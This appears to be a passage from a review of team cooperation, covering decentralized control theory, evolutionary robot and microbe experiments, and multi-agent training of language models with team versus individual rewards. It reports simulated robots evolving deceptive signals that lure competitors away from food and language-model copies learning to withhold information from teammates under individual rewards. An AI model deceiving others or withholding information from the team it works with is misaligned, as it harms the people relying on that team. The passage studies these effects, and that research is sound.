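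Below the threshold, the best first policy has no simple form. As the starting state gets larger, the ratio of the state the controller produces to the starting state does not approach a fixed value. Lu and Li prove that no function in a very broad class of well-behaved functions exactly matches such a policy. That class includes everything a finite neural network with the common piecewise-linear units can compute, so no such network can be exactly optimal. A network might still come very close, since the result covers only exact representation, not how much an approximation loses.

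### The cost of finding the best policies

A real search has many steps, and on each of them a robot's action can change what its teammates see next. The Dec-POMDP covers such cases. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) defines it as a tuple $\langle I, S, \vec{A}, T, R, \vec{\Omega}, O\rangle$:

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $I$ | the members | four robots |
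| $S$ | the possible states, including a starting state | positions of the robots, the doors and the injured person |
| $\vec{A}$ | each member's possible actions | move, open a door, send a message |
| $T$ | the probability of each next state, given the state and everyone's actions | an opened door usually stays open |
| $R$ | one reward, given the state and everyone's actions | 1 when a robot reaches the person |
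| $\vec{\Omega}$ | each member's possible observations | camera images |
| $O$ | the probability of each set of observations | a camera misses a person behind smoke |

The aim is to choose one policy per member to maximize the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps (the horizon).

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, proved that deciding whether any set of policies reaches a given expected total reward is NEXP-complete when the team has two or more members and the horizon is shorter than the number of states. This means the problem is as hard as any in NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer could check a proposed solution in exponential time.

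It follows that no algorithm can solve every team problem in time polynomial in the problem's size, although such algorithms exist for a single agent that sees the whole state. The worst cases for a team very likely take doubly exponential time, though this has not been proved, whereas known methods for a single agent with partial observations take exponential time.

Suppose a robot chooses between two actions at each step and gets one of two observations between steps. Over ten steps it could face 1,023 different histories, so it has $2^{1023}$ possible policies, and two such robots have $2^{2046}$ pairs. A robot working alone can avoid searching through all its policies by reducing its history to a set of probabilities for the states of the world and planning from those. Mahajan and Mannan (2013), in *Decentralized stochastic control*, explain that this does not carry over directly to teams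 because one member's expected cost depends on the others' past and future policies. For example, what a robot should infer from a teammate's silence depends on when that teammate would have spoken.

The proof by Bernstein and colleagues shows how a team with a common payoff can face an excessively hard coordination problem. They turn a puzzle, in which tiles with matching edges must cover an enormous grid, into a team problem. The environment tells each of two members about one square of the grid, and each must name a tile for its square without knowing the other's square. The team loses a point if the two answers could not belong to one correct tiling. The members can be sure of never losing a point only if their policies contain a complete solution to the puzzle.

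The result concerns exact solutions in the worst case, and some teams' problems are easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) reports that adding a set of goal states does not reduce the complexity. But if members do not affect one another's movements or observations, and their combined observations reveal the whole state, the problem is only NP-complete. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case exactly, though the 2014 policy iteration method can get within any chosen margin of the optimum. Engineers who train a team by gradient steps get policies that score well without trying to solve the problem exactly, and they usually cannot tell how much better the best policies would be.

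### The imagined coordinator

Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis (2012) show in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* how to rewrite a team's problem as a problem for one decision-maker. They separate the information all members share from each member's private information, and imagine a coordinator who sees only the shared information. The coordinator gives each member a *prescription*, which is a rule for turning private information into an action. It uses rules rather than direct orders such as "turn left" because the right move may depend on what a robot's camera shows. If all four robots have heard over the radio that the ground floor is clear, the coordinator might prescribe that any robot near the stairs go up and any other robot check its corridor.

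In a small example, two members each have one private yes-or-no observation and share another, and each chooses between two actions. Each member has 16 possible policies, which makes 256 pairs to compare. The coordinator can solve a separate problem for each value of the shared observation. Each problem has 16 pairs of prescriptions, so the coordinator compares only 32 pairs in total.

When there are many steps, the coordinator has the same kind of problem as a single agent with partial observations, except that the hidden state includes the members' private information as well as the outside world. Nayyar and colleagues prove that every team strategy corresponds to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa. Methods for single agents therefore apply to teams. The problem is still complex because the coordinator chooses among whole rules, and their number grows exponentially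 with the number of private histories a member might have.

The coordinator is a calculation that every member can do from their common information, so no one needs to build it. Each member gets the same result and carries out its own part of what the coordinator would prescribe. The calculation uses less information than any one member has. If the members share no information once the search begins, the coordinator has nothing to observe and must fix every rule in advance, so it does the same job as the designer.

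This equivalence is not evidence that a team is one agent, because it holds for every strategy, including one that makes all four robots drive into walls. Gardner and Grafen's correspondences can fail for some groups and hold for others, whereas any team that fits the model of Nayyar and colleagues has an imagined coordinator, however badly the team performs. The rewriting also assumes that members carry out their prescriptions. Members that share one payoff have no reason to refuse, but a member with its own interests might refuse a prescription that sacrificed it for the others.

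### A trap for two members

In the simplest case that separates the two kinds of optimum, two members each choose A or B without seeing the other's choice.

| | Other chooses A | Other chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Member chooses A** | 10 | 0 |
| **Member chooses B** | 0 | 6 |

If both members choose B, the team gets 6. If only one switches to A, the team gets 0, but if both switch, it gets 10. Both B is therefore a person-by-person optimum, since neither member can improve the payoff by switching alone, but the team optimum is both A. A hypothetical coordinator would easily choose both A because it compares pairs of choices.

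Natural selection can get stuck in the same way under repression of competition, as with the burrow that needs two diggers. Suppose animals live in pairs, the payoff is the pair's number of offspring, and the two partners share the offspring equally. A rare A in a population of Bs almost always has a B partner, so it cannot spread, and correspondences IV and VI both fail. If partners are clones, the first A lives with another A, and the pair has 10 offspring instead of the usual 6.

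Running both members on one network looks like the clonal case, since any change reaches both. Yet gradient training can still end at B. Let $p$ be the probability that the shared policy chooses A, with each member drawing its choice independently. The expected payoff and its slope are

$$V(p) = 10p^2 + 6(1-p)^2, \qquad V'(p) = 32p - 12.$$

The slope is zero at $p = 0.375$, where the payoff is at its lowest, 3.75. If training starts above that point, the average update moves $p$ towards 1 and the team learns to choose A. If it starts below, the average update moves $p$ towards 0 and the team learns to choose B.

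Small changes fail because they rarely lead both members to choose A at the same time. If $p$ rises from 0 to 0.1, both members choose A only 1% of the time but mismatch 18% of the time, and the expected payoff falls from 6 to 4.96. Two separate networks that start from the same $p$ reach the same result as a shared network. Each has a slope of $16p - 6$, which changes sign at the same point as the shared network's slope, so they move in the same direction.

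Emmons and colleagues prove a general version of this. If members are interchangeable, share one payoff and use one policy, then any policy that no small shared change can improve is a Nash equilibrium. As in the example, if one member could gain by switching alone, all members could shift a tiny amount of probability to that action. Cases in which exactly one of them switched would far outnumber cases in which several did, so the shared change would raise the expected payoff. Once shared training reaches such an equilibrium, retraining one member cannot help, so engineers would have to change at least two to improve the payoff. The theorem guarantees only a person-by-person optimum. One policy without labels can also miss the team optimum in games that reward members for acting differently. The proof requires that training can shift small amounts of probability to a single action, which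 some kinds of policy do not allow.

Emmons and colleagues also measured how often local search finds the best shared policy. They generated games with two to five players and two to five actions, and ran the search from random starting points. A single run found the best known policy up to 93% of the time in small games with random payoffs, but as little as 24% in larger ones and in games that reward matching choices. The best of ten runs succeeded at least 87% of the time. The replicator equation, a standard model of how strategies spread in an evolving population, gave almost the same figures as the engineering method. In the A/B game, a starting $p$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 leads to B 37.5% of the time, and ten independent starts all lead to B about once in 18,000 attempts.

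Sharing parameters does help when the training program tests large changes. Suppose that both members always choose B, and the program draws a new $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1, keeping it if the team does better. The new $p$ has to exceed 0.75 to beat the current payoff of 6, so a quarter of trials succeed. If the members have separate networks and the program draws a new $p$ for both at once, about 11% succeed. If it replaces one network at a time, none do. The advantage of clones in correspondence IV also depends on large changes. If mutations could only change $p$ slightly, a clonal population of Bs would be stuck too.

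### When members pay their own costs

The economist Theodore Groves points out that standard problems in team theory involve no conflict of interest and so have no incentive problem, an issue that concerns many economists who study organizations. Employees, however, usually have interests of their own. Bengt Holmström proved that when team members bear private costs and must divide the proceeds among themselves, no rule that always distributes exactly what the team produces can make the most efficient levels of effort a Nash equilibrium.

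Suppose four people work together, and an effort of $e$ adds $e$ to the team's output but costs the worker $e^2/2$. The total benefit, net of costs, is greatest when everyone chooses an effort of 1. Output is then 4, and if it is shared equally, each worker gets 1 and keeps 0.5 after costs. But a worker who cuts effort to 0.25 loses only a quarter of the missing output and saves nearly all the cost, ending up with about 0.78. When everyone reasons this way, effort falls to 0.25 and each worker is left with about 0.22. Unequal shares do not solve the problem. A worker will choose an effort of 1 only if paid a full unit for each extra unit of output, so four such workers would have to be paid four units for every extra unit they produced.

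An outsider can solve this problem by paying each worker an amount equal to the whole output in return for a fixed fee. If each fee is 3, everyone chooses an effort of 1 and is left with 0.5, as before. The outsider takes in an output of 4 and fees of 12, pays out 16, and breaks even. If output fell to 3, the outsider would take in 15 and pay out 12, profiting from the shortfall.

A training program can do what the outsider does without needing any money, because a reward is only a number. It can credit each of the four robots with the full score of 1. Holmström's problem returns if engineers divide the score into quarters and subtract each robot's own battery use from its share. Each robot would then learn to do too little, and the robots would be in conflict in Bourke's sense, because if one worked harder, the other three would score higher and it would score lower.

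A common payoff does guarantee that the efficient arrangement is stable once the team reaches it. Two members of a team with one payoff may never move from B to A, but once both are choosing A, neither can gain by switching. Holmström's workers, by contrast, would abandon the efficient arrangement even if someone set it up for them.

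## Selection experiments: clonal and mixed groups of robots and organisms

In nature, close relatives often also succeed or fail together, so it is hard to tell whether relatedness or shared outcomes led them to cooperate. Selection experiments can separate the two because researchers choose independently whether groupmates are genetically identical and whether to breed from the best individuals or the best groups. Jha and colleagues' maze experiment similarly separates the effects of a shared network and a shared reward in language models.

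### Ten robots and four breeding schemes

In *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation* (2009), Waibel, Keller and Floreano evolved teams of ten simulated robots that pushed tokens towards a white wall. One robot could push a small token, but a large token needed at least two robots. A small neural network turned each robot's sensor readings into wheel speeds, and the robot's genome was the string of bits that encoded the network's weights.

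Each generation had 100 teams. A program scored them in ten three-minute trials, chose parents with probability proportional to their scores, sometimes recombined the parents' genomes, and added random mutations. To make a clonal team, it produced one new genome and copied it into all ten robots. To make a mixed team, it produced ten new genomes, each from its own pair of parents. Under individual selection, the program picked parents from the whole population by their own scores. Under team selection, it picked teams by their total scores, then took a random member of each chosen mixed team as a parent, regardless of that robot's own score.

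In the first of three tasks, the arena held six small tokens, each worth a point to the robot that pushed it to the wall, so the robots had no need to cooperate. In the second, it held four large tokens, each worth a point to every member of the team. Pushing these required cooperation, but cooperating put no robot at a disadvantage to its teammates. In the third, the arena held both kinds, which made cooperation altruistic, because a robot that pushed small tokens earned points that its teammates did not and still received a point for each large token they pushed.

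Waibel and colleagues ran each combination of scheme and task 20 times for 300 generations, then tested the best team from each run another 1,000 times.

| Breeding scheme | Small tokens only | Large tokens only | Both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clonal teams, individual selection | middle | high | high, favouring large tokens |
| Clonal teams, team selection | middle | high | high, favouring large tokens |
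| Mixed teams, individual selection | best, near the maximum | lower | lower, favouring small tokens |
| Mixed teams, team selection | worst | lower | lower, favouring large tokens |

Individually selected mixed teams did best with small tokens because each generation tested 1,000 genomes, compared with 100 for clonal teams. The advantage disappeared when Waibel and colleagues gave both kinds of team the same number of genomes and trials per genome.

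With large tokens, the best clonal teams scored up to 70% higher than the mixed teams, and equalizing the genomes did not close the gap. The researchers then gave the points for each large token only to the two robots that pushed it, five each. Under this rule, individually selected mixed teams did better than team-selected mixed teams, but still not as well as clonal teams. Waibel and colleagues suggest that a robot in a mixed team has a harder problem because it must coordinate with nine different partners, who change every generation. If so, part of the benefit of clonality was easier coordination rather than less conflict.

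The effects of team composition and level of selection are easiest to tell apart in the results with both kinds of token. Individually selected robots in mixed teams collected most of the small tokens and few of the large ones. Either clonality or team selection was enough to reverse this preference. In clonal teams, the level of selection made no significant difference on any task, because all ten members carried the same genome and a team's chance of being selected equalled the sum of its members' chances.

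Mixed teams under team selection are a nearly pure case of repression of competition, because every member of a chosen team has the same chance of becoming a parent. Gardner and Grafen's theory would predict their preference for large tokens, but these teams did not score significantly higher than the individually selected mixed teams. Price's equation suggests why. In randomly assembled teams of ten, the variance between teams in a gene's average frequency is only a tenth of what it would be in clonal teams. If the team's benefit is proportional to the number of carriers, selection between teams therefore changes the gene's frequency only a tenth as fast. Team selection removed the conflict but not the problem of credit assignment, since it discards good robots in bad teams and keeps bad robots in good ones.

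Waibel and colleagues also changed the scoring partway through one experiment with individually selected mixed teams. For 300 generations, the two robots that pushed a large token received all its points, and the robots came to favour large tokens. The program then began to divide those points equally among all ten members. By generation 500, the robots favoured small tokens and the teams' scores had fallen. Sharing the points for large tokens did not align the robots' interests, because each robot still kept the points for the small tokens it pushed and the program still selected robots individually. Individual bonuses on top of a team reward could cause the same problem for agents with separate networks.

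Waibel and colleagues recommend clonal teams for tasks that need cooperation but not specialization, preferably with many teams so that evolution does not settle too early on a poor solution. They call clonal teams a "safe choice" when engineers cannot estimate how much cooperation a task needs. They recommend individually selected mixed teams for tasks without cooperation, and advise against mixed teams under team selection for any of the three tasks. This advice may not apply to reinforcement learning. The robots in mixed teams had new partners every generation, whereas four separate networks usually train with the same partners throughout and can adapt to them.

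### Hamilton's rule with known costs and benefits

Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) note in *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* that relatively few empirical tests of Hamilton's rule exist. One reason is that biologists can rarely measure how much helping costs an animal or benefits others. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) avoided this difficulty in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* by using robots and setting the costs and benefits themselves.

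Eight simulated robots foraged in an arena with eight food items. Each robot's network had an extra output that determined whether the robot kept or shared the items it brought to the wall. The robot earned *c* points for each item it kept, but when it shared an item, the other seven robots split *b* points equally and it got nothing. The program always selected parents by their individual scores.

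To vary relatedness, the researchers filled the groups with different proportions of clones. If a group contains three copies of one genome, three of another and two of a third, the chance that two robots picked at random from it are clones of each other is 14 in 56, which gives a relatedness of 0.25. The experiment combined five values of relatedness, from 0 to 1, with five ratios of *c* to *b*. For each combination, 20 separate populations of 200 groups evolved for 500 generations.

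As Hamilton's rule predicts, sharing spread in every case where relatedness exceeded *c*/*b*. When relatedness equalled *c*/*b*, the average level of sharing stayed near its starting value of one half, but individual populations drifted far from it in both directions. The rule predicts this too, because neither keeping nor sharing has an advantage at that point.

The rule worked even though the robots violated some of its usual assumptions. Many mutations had large effects, and in about 59% of tests the effect of one mutation depended on whether the robot carried another. But the payoffs were additive by design, so one robot's decision to share was worth the same whatever the others did, unlike in cases such as the burrow that needs two diggers. The experiment is strong evidence about when helping spreads, but it does not test whether a group without conflict will discover a behaviour that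 works only if several members change together.

### Helpful and deceptive signals

An earlier experiment by the same laboratory did involve such a behaviour. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) placed ten simulated robots in a three-metre arena with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Each robot could turn on a blue light that the others could see. Doing so near food helped the rest of the colony find it, but only eight robots could feed at once, so a signalling robot risked losing its place.

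Colonies again consisted of either clones or unrelated robots. The program bred from either the best 20% of robots or all the robots in the best 20% of colonies. For each of the four combinations, 20 populations of 100 colonies evolved for 500 generations. Floreano and colleagues compared these with populations in which they had disabled the robots' blue lights.

The lights improved performance in three of the four combinations, but not for unrelated robots under individual selection. These robots tended to light up when far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations they still moved towards blue light. On average, their colonies did worse than colonies without lights. Floreano and colleagues think the attraction evolved first. Robots that lit up at random were most crowded around the food, so blue light helped others find it. Robots could then gain by lighting up elsewhere and drawing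 competitors away. Consistent with this account, the attraction weakened over the last 200 generations.

Clones under colony selection had no such conflict, but they did not all reach the best solution. In 12 populations they signalled near the food and scored about 260 on average, while in the other eight they signalled near the poison and scored about 197. None of these populations changed systems in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have ruined communication. This is the A/B trap again, and a shared genome did not help because a single mutation was unlikely to change both in the right way.

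The clonal colonies also performed better under colony selection than under individual selection, even with the lights disabled, so the level of selection sometimes mattered even among genetically identical robots. Colony selection may have worked better because a robot's own score depends partly on luck, and the average score of ten copies better reflects the quality of their genome. Waibel and colleagues looked for a similar effect in their token tasks by breeding only from the best 30%, but found no significant difference.

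By Gardner's standard, a colony's signal of lighting up around food and its members' response are good evidence of an adaptation for feeding the colony, because they fit together and evolved through their effect on its success. Each robot's network connected ten inputs directly to three outputs through 30 weights, and its only memory was a fading trace of contact with food or poison. Such a robot can move towards blue light without representing food as something to obtain. Floreano and colleagues measured foraging and signalling but did not test whether a colony would find another way to guide its members if the lights failed. Their results are evidence about which behaviours selection favours, but they leave open whether the robots or the colony had a goal.

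### Cheating in amoebae and fungi

When food runs out, cells of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*, a cellular slime mould, gather into a fruiting body. About 20% of them die to form a stalk, and the rest become spores. A genetic line cheats if it supplies more than its fair share of the spores and less than its fair share of the stalk.

In *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) re-examined cells that Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues had evolved for a 2011 study. That study began with 24 populations descended from one clone. In each of 31 rounds, the cells grew, formed fruiting bodies and produced spores, and the researchers mixed a million spores thoroughly before starting the next round. After about 290 generations, 19 of the populations cheated their ancestor when mixed with it. On average, 31% of clones could no longer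 form a fruiting body on their own, and in one population 69% could not.

Relatedness is similarity above the population average, so it was low here even though all the cells came from one clone. A cell with a new mutation could exploit its neighbours because they were no more likely to carry the mutation than any other cell in the population. A team that runs on one set of weights does not face quite the same danger, but it could if engineers copied the network and then trained the copies separately.

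Losing the ability to fruit might have helped the amoebae in some other way, for example by making them better at eating bacteria. Walker and colleagues tested this by evolving populations in which they prevented the multicellular stage. Non-fruiting mutants increased little, so their advantage in the original experiment probably came from cheating.

Growth from a single cell protects against such mutants because their descendants soon have only one another to exploit. Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* describes how the 2011 study estimated how strong this protection is. The researchers repeatedly transferred one randomly chosen amoeba to a new plate in each of 90 lines, which prevented selection from removing the mutants. None of the lines lost the ability to fruit. This implied a low mutation rate, from which the researchers calculated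 that an amoeba colony could grow from one cell to the size of a blue whale before cheaters became a problem.

The 24 populations had no high-relatedness counterpart for comparison. *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters* (Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen, 2016) supplied one using two variants of the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, only one of which could fuse with other individuals. Cooperation remained high in the variant that could not fuse but declined in every replicate of the other, where spore yield fell threefold on average. Cheating mutants invested less in the body and did better when they fused with cooperators.

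Relatedness can also affect evolution in ways unrelated to cheating. Saxer, Brock and colleagues (2010), in *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness*, mixed eight wild strains of *Dictyostelium*. After the experiment, the same strain dominated all 12 high-relatedness populations, while three strains dominated all 12 low-relatedness populations. According to the title, cheating did not account for this difference.

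A mixed group can perform well even when it contains cheaters, so high performance is weak evidence that a group is free of conflict. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, Driscoll and Travisano (2017) evolved yeast that formed clonal clusters, which then joined into larger groups. These groups outperformed solitary clusters, even though joining with non-relatives also let fast-growing single cells benefit without contributing.

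### Hens selected by the cage

The geneticist William Muir applied team selection to farm animals. A hen may lay many eggs at the expense of her cagemates, and *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* reports that the most productive hens are also the most aggressive. Breeding from them can therefore lower the total number of eggs.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a selection experiment that began in 1982. Muir housed the daughters of each male together and kept or rejected each family as a group. The cages held nine birds, according to the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, similar to that of an unselected line whose hens lived alone.

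The change was impressively fast, but the experiment, unlike the robot experiments, does not separate the causes. The caged hens were relatives, so genetic similarity and group selection worked together, and the comparison line lived in different cages and underwent no selection. The case for group selection without relatedness comes from flour beetle experiments that the review also covers. In those experiments, selecting randomly formed groups changed population size in the intended direction, while selecting individuals did not.

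Selection made Muir's hens less dangerous to one another but presumably not mutually dependent, so their groups were still far from a transition.

### Growing together and coming together

Experiments lasting a few hundred generations are too short to produce anything like an animal's body, so biologists also compare existing species. *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) covers 168 multicellular species. In 149 of them, the group grows as cells stay with their parents, so it is clonal. In the other 19, cells come together and may be unrelated, although their relatedness can be as high as 0.98.

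The researchers asked which species must form a multicellular body to complete their life cycle and which can also complete it as single cells. Multicellularity had become obligatory in nine of the 12 lineages with clonal groups, but in none of the five lineages where separate cells come together to form groups. Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many cell types on average and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Clonal groups contained about 100 times as many cells, but this difference was not statistically significant, because group size varied widely and multicellularity has evolved independently only a few times.

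The figures fit the view that clonality helps groups complete a transition, but clonality is not sufficient, because three clonal lineages did not become obligately multicellular. Fisher and colleagues also measured dependence more directly than conflict. They counted the obligately multicellular species as new individuals because clonality implies no conflict among their cells, but they did not measure conflict in each species.

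Another difficulty is that cells in a body that starts as one cell share a developmental history as well as genes, which may make it easier for them to coordinate and specialize. Fisher and colleagues regard this as part of the mechanism, not as a rival explanation, since natural selection must still favour the specialized cells. The robot experiments give some reason to think that easier coordination matters in its own right, because clonal teams brought in more large tokens than mixed teams even when every robot received the same points and none could gain at its teammates' expense.

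## Training experiments that vary who receives the reward

Clonal robots cooperated about equally well whether the breeding program selected individuals or whole teams. Copies of a language model trained by gradient steps do not always follow this pattern. Jha and colleagues found that four copies of one network learned to share information when rewarded as a team, but many copies withheld it when rewarded individually. Other researchers have tried rewards between these two extremes, and in one game agents did better when they shared rewards with only some of the others.

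### Pooling private numbers

Besides the maze, Jha and colleagues used a task that no copy can solve alone. Each of four copies receives a private number from 1 to 99, and the team succeeds if at least one copy submits all four numbers in ascending order. At any time, a copy can message one teammate or all of them, or read its own messages. There is no leader or turn order. The model, Qwen3-0.6B, is very small by current standards.

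The team reward in both tasks is

$$R = S\left(1 - 0.25\,\min\left(1, \frac{\sum_{i}|\tau_i|}{NL}\right)\right),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the team succeeds and 0 if it fails, $|\tau_i|$ is the amount of text that copy $i$ generated, $N$ is the number of copies and $L$ is the text allowance of each. Failed teams pay nothing for their text, so they cannot gain by giving up early. The reward depends on the team's best answer. Jha and colleagues decided against an average because it would pay each copy for being right itself, which might encourage the copies to work separately and then argue.

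As in the maze, the program compares eight teams on each problem. The weight for everything that the members of team $g$ wrote is

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight team rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Messages, private reasoning and final answers all get this weight. Zarov and colleagues also gave all members of a team the same credit.

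For comparison, the researchers trained a second group of copies with individual rewards. Each copy scored 1 or 0 for its own answer, minus the same penalty for the team's text, and the program compared the scores of all 32 copies that had worked on the problem. A third group learned by imitation, training on everything that successful teams wrote and nothing from teams that failed. After 200 updates, the researchers tested each group six times on each of 32 new problems.

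| Training | Numbers pooled correctly | Maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 93% | 90% |
| Individual reward | 13% | 91% |
| Imitation of successful teams | 35% | not run |
| Team reward, no messages | not run | 70% |
| Copies trained alone, tested in fours | not run | 80% |
| Communicating team before reinforcement learning | 2% | 85% |

Under the team reward, most teams settled on a routine in which each copy announced its number to everyone once, before reading anything. In 71% of the teams that still failed, a copy had received all four numbers but wrote one down incorrectly.

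Imitation also used the team's success as its standard, so a conflict of interest cannot explain why it did so much worse. Successful teams also send redundant messages and take wasted steps, and imitation reinforces these along with the useful messages and steps. Comparing successful teams with failed ones cancels out whatever both did. The program therefore needed a good way of learning from the result as well as a common objective.

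Individual rewards led to a different kind of failure. Late in training, nearly half of the copies read their messages before sending their own number, and many never sent it. In 85% of teams, the least active copy sent nothing. Of the failures, 74% involved a copy that had never sent a message.

Copies that stayed silent had a small advantage, giving the right answer 5.6% of the time compared with 1.8% for copies that sent messages. But their teams succeeded about six percentage points less often than other teams working on the same problem. These figures are correlations, but the same pattern appeared early in training in all three groups, including the one with a team reward. Training responded to the silent copy's advantage under individual rewards, but only to the team's loss under the team reward.

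The silent copies do not seem to have worked out that silence increased their reward. In their written reasoning, they mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of turns and planned to send the number in 47%. Jha and colleagues used the same prompt in every condition, so these copies had also read that the whole team shared one reward. Some may have been sidetracked by an incoming message. Under individual rewards, 54% of copies that received a message during their first stretch of reasoning never sent one themselves, compared with 16% of the others. The training updates could make this habit more common without giving any copy a selfish plan.

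### Why identical weights did not help

Natural selection favours the help that a skin cell gives an egg cell because the two carry the same genes. Individual-reward training has no equivalent, because it weights each copy's actions only by that copy's own result, not by any benefit to identical copies.

Suppose that in one of the eight teams, three copies send their numbers, and the fourth sends nothing, collects all the numbers and answers correctly. No other copy in any team answers correctly. Ignoring the penalty for text, the individual-reward program gives the fourth copy's actions a weight of about +5.6. The three senders, who made the answer possible, get about −0.2, the same as copies in teams that shared nothing. Under the team reward, all four get about +2.6.

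The same point holds in general. Let $a_i$ be everything that copy $i$ did, $h_i$ what it had observed, and $r_j$ the score of copy $j$. A program that wanted to raise the total score of all the copies would follow the gradient

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{E}\Big[\sum_j r_j\Big] = \sum_i \sum_j \mathrm{E}\big[r_j\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)\big].$$

With four copies, the double sum has 16 terms. Individual-reward training keeps the four in which $i$ equals $j$ and drops the 12 that connect one copy's actions to another copy's score. Sharing the parameters $\theta$ across all four copies does not restore those terms. A team reward includes each copy's effect on its teammates because it multiplies the gradient term for each copy's actions by the whole team's result.

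In a simpler game, two copies of one network can each help the other. Helping lowers the helper's score by 0.1 and raises the other copy's by 1. If both help with probability $p$, each copy's expected score is $0.9p$, which is highest when both always help. But whatever the other copy does, a copy scores 0.1 less when it helps, so individual-reward updates push $p$ towards 0. Natural selection among clones would push $p$ towards 1, because a relatedness of 1 times a benefit of 1 exceeds the helper's loss of 0.1.

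Jha and colleagues call the result a social dilemma, meaning that each copy does better by holding back, although all would do better if all shared. Their scoring method also makes teammates compete slightly, because it compares each copy with the average of all 32, and a copy that helps a teammate succeed raises that average.

The clonal robots avoided this dilemma because their breeding program tested whole genomes, and each genome's success depended on all ten of its copies. Whether shared parameters align the members therefore depends on the training method. If a complete network is scored by how all its copies do, the score includes the benefits of helping. The usual gradient method credits each copy's actions separately, so it leaves out those benefits unless engineers add them to the reward.

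### The maze, where each copy can succeed alone

In the maze, copies with individual rewards did as well as copies with a team reward, with a statistically insignificant difference of one percentage point. Jha and colleagues explain that any copy can reach the exit alone, though its teammates' messages help, so there is little conflict between a copy helping its teammates and succeeding itself.

This result is weaker evidence than the one from pooling numbers. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model to imitate scripted explorers that announced which branch they were taking and reported dead ends. That training alone brought success to 85%, and 200 updates of reinforcement learning added only about five percentage points with either reward. The copies could have kept their cooperative behavior simply because reinforcement learning changed the model so little.

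Teammates' interests could also conflict in the individual version, because the maze closed as soon as one copy reached the exit, so at most one member of each team earned a reward. Announcing a branch helps the copy that announces it by keeping teammates out of the way, but reporting a dead end may help a teammate reach the exit first. Copies might have learned to stop reporting dead ends if they had trained for longer or without the demonstrations. Jha and colleagues trained copies from scratch in the maze under a team reward, but not in teams with individual rewards.

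The researchers acknowledge that they used only two tasks, small models and one training run per condition. The six rounds of tests show how much one trained network's performance varies, but not how much a second training run would differ. The 80-point gap in pooling numbers is large and fits the growing silence the researchers observed during training. The tie between two single runs in the maze is weaker evidence.

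### Rewards that partly count others' results

Engineers can add some of the benefit to others back into each agent's reward without giving every agent the same reward. Rosseau and colleagues did this by basing rewards on shared genes. In the two-copy game above, training with such a reward would favour helping whenever the two agents shared more than a tenth of their genes.

In their second experiment, agents could not recognize one another and had to treat every partner alike. The researchers placed 64 agents in eight communities, each with its own genotype, and varied how common links between communities were. Agents cooperated more when these links were rarer and when the benefit of cooperation was larger. Biologists likewise expect more cooperation among animals that stay near their birthplace, since their neighbours are likely to be relatives. Some cooperation appeared in these networks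 even without the genetic reward, so the reward did not cause all of it.

The agents learned only from tables of values and played only one-step games. Rosseau and colleagues propose a richer world in which agents gather food, fight and reproduce. They suggest that all the agents could run on one network, with a label for each genotype, to save computing power. Two agents with no genes in common could then be enemies while running on the same weights, because relatedness would depend on the reward and the network would only store the agents' behaviour.

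OpenAI had earlier used an adjustable mixture of own and team rewards for OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a champion's level with five characters called heroes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) calls the setting "team spirit" and defines it as

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar{\rho}.$$

Here $\rho_i$ is what hero $i$ earned, $\bar{\rho}$ is the average over the five heroes, and $\tau$ is the team spirit. If one hero earns 1 and the others earn nothing, then at $\tau = 0$ that hero keeps the whole reward, and at $\tau = 1$ each hero gets 0.2. At $\tau = 0.5$, that hero gets 0.6 and each teammate gets 0.1.

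Team spirit resembles relatedness, but on a different scale. The reward a teammate earns counts $\tau/(5-4\tau)$ times as much as the reward a hero earns itself. A team spirit of 0.5 corresponds to a relatedness of only one sixth, less than that of half-siblings, and only a team spirit of 1 corresponds to the relatedness of clones. The engineers wanted team spirit to reach 1 eventually because they cared about the success of the whole team. They used lower values early in training to give each hero a less noisy signal about its own fighting skills.

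*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) describes a more recent scheme that rewards language models for informing their teammates. The agents hold different ratings of several options and must find the best one. An agent receives a reward when its message makes its teammates' estimates of the right answer more accurate, but not for repeating a rating or making a lucky guess without evidence. It can also receive a reward for asking a useful question. If the answer would raise the probability that two teammates each give to the correct option from ¼ to ½, the question has a potential value of two bits, one for each teammate. Under this rule, a copy with a private number would have a reason to send it even if it received no share of the team's success.

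### Separate policies with a shared motive

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, tried nearly the reverse of the individual-reward experiment by Jha and colleagues. They gave each agent its own policy network, but all the agents in a game shared a very small reward network. This network took in what every agent had recently earned and added a bonus or a penalty to each agent's own earnings.

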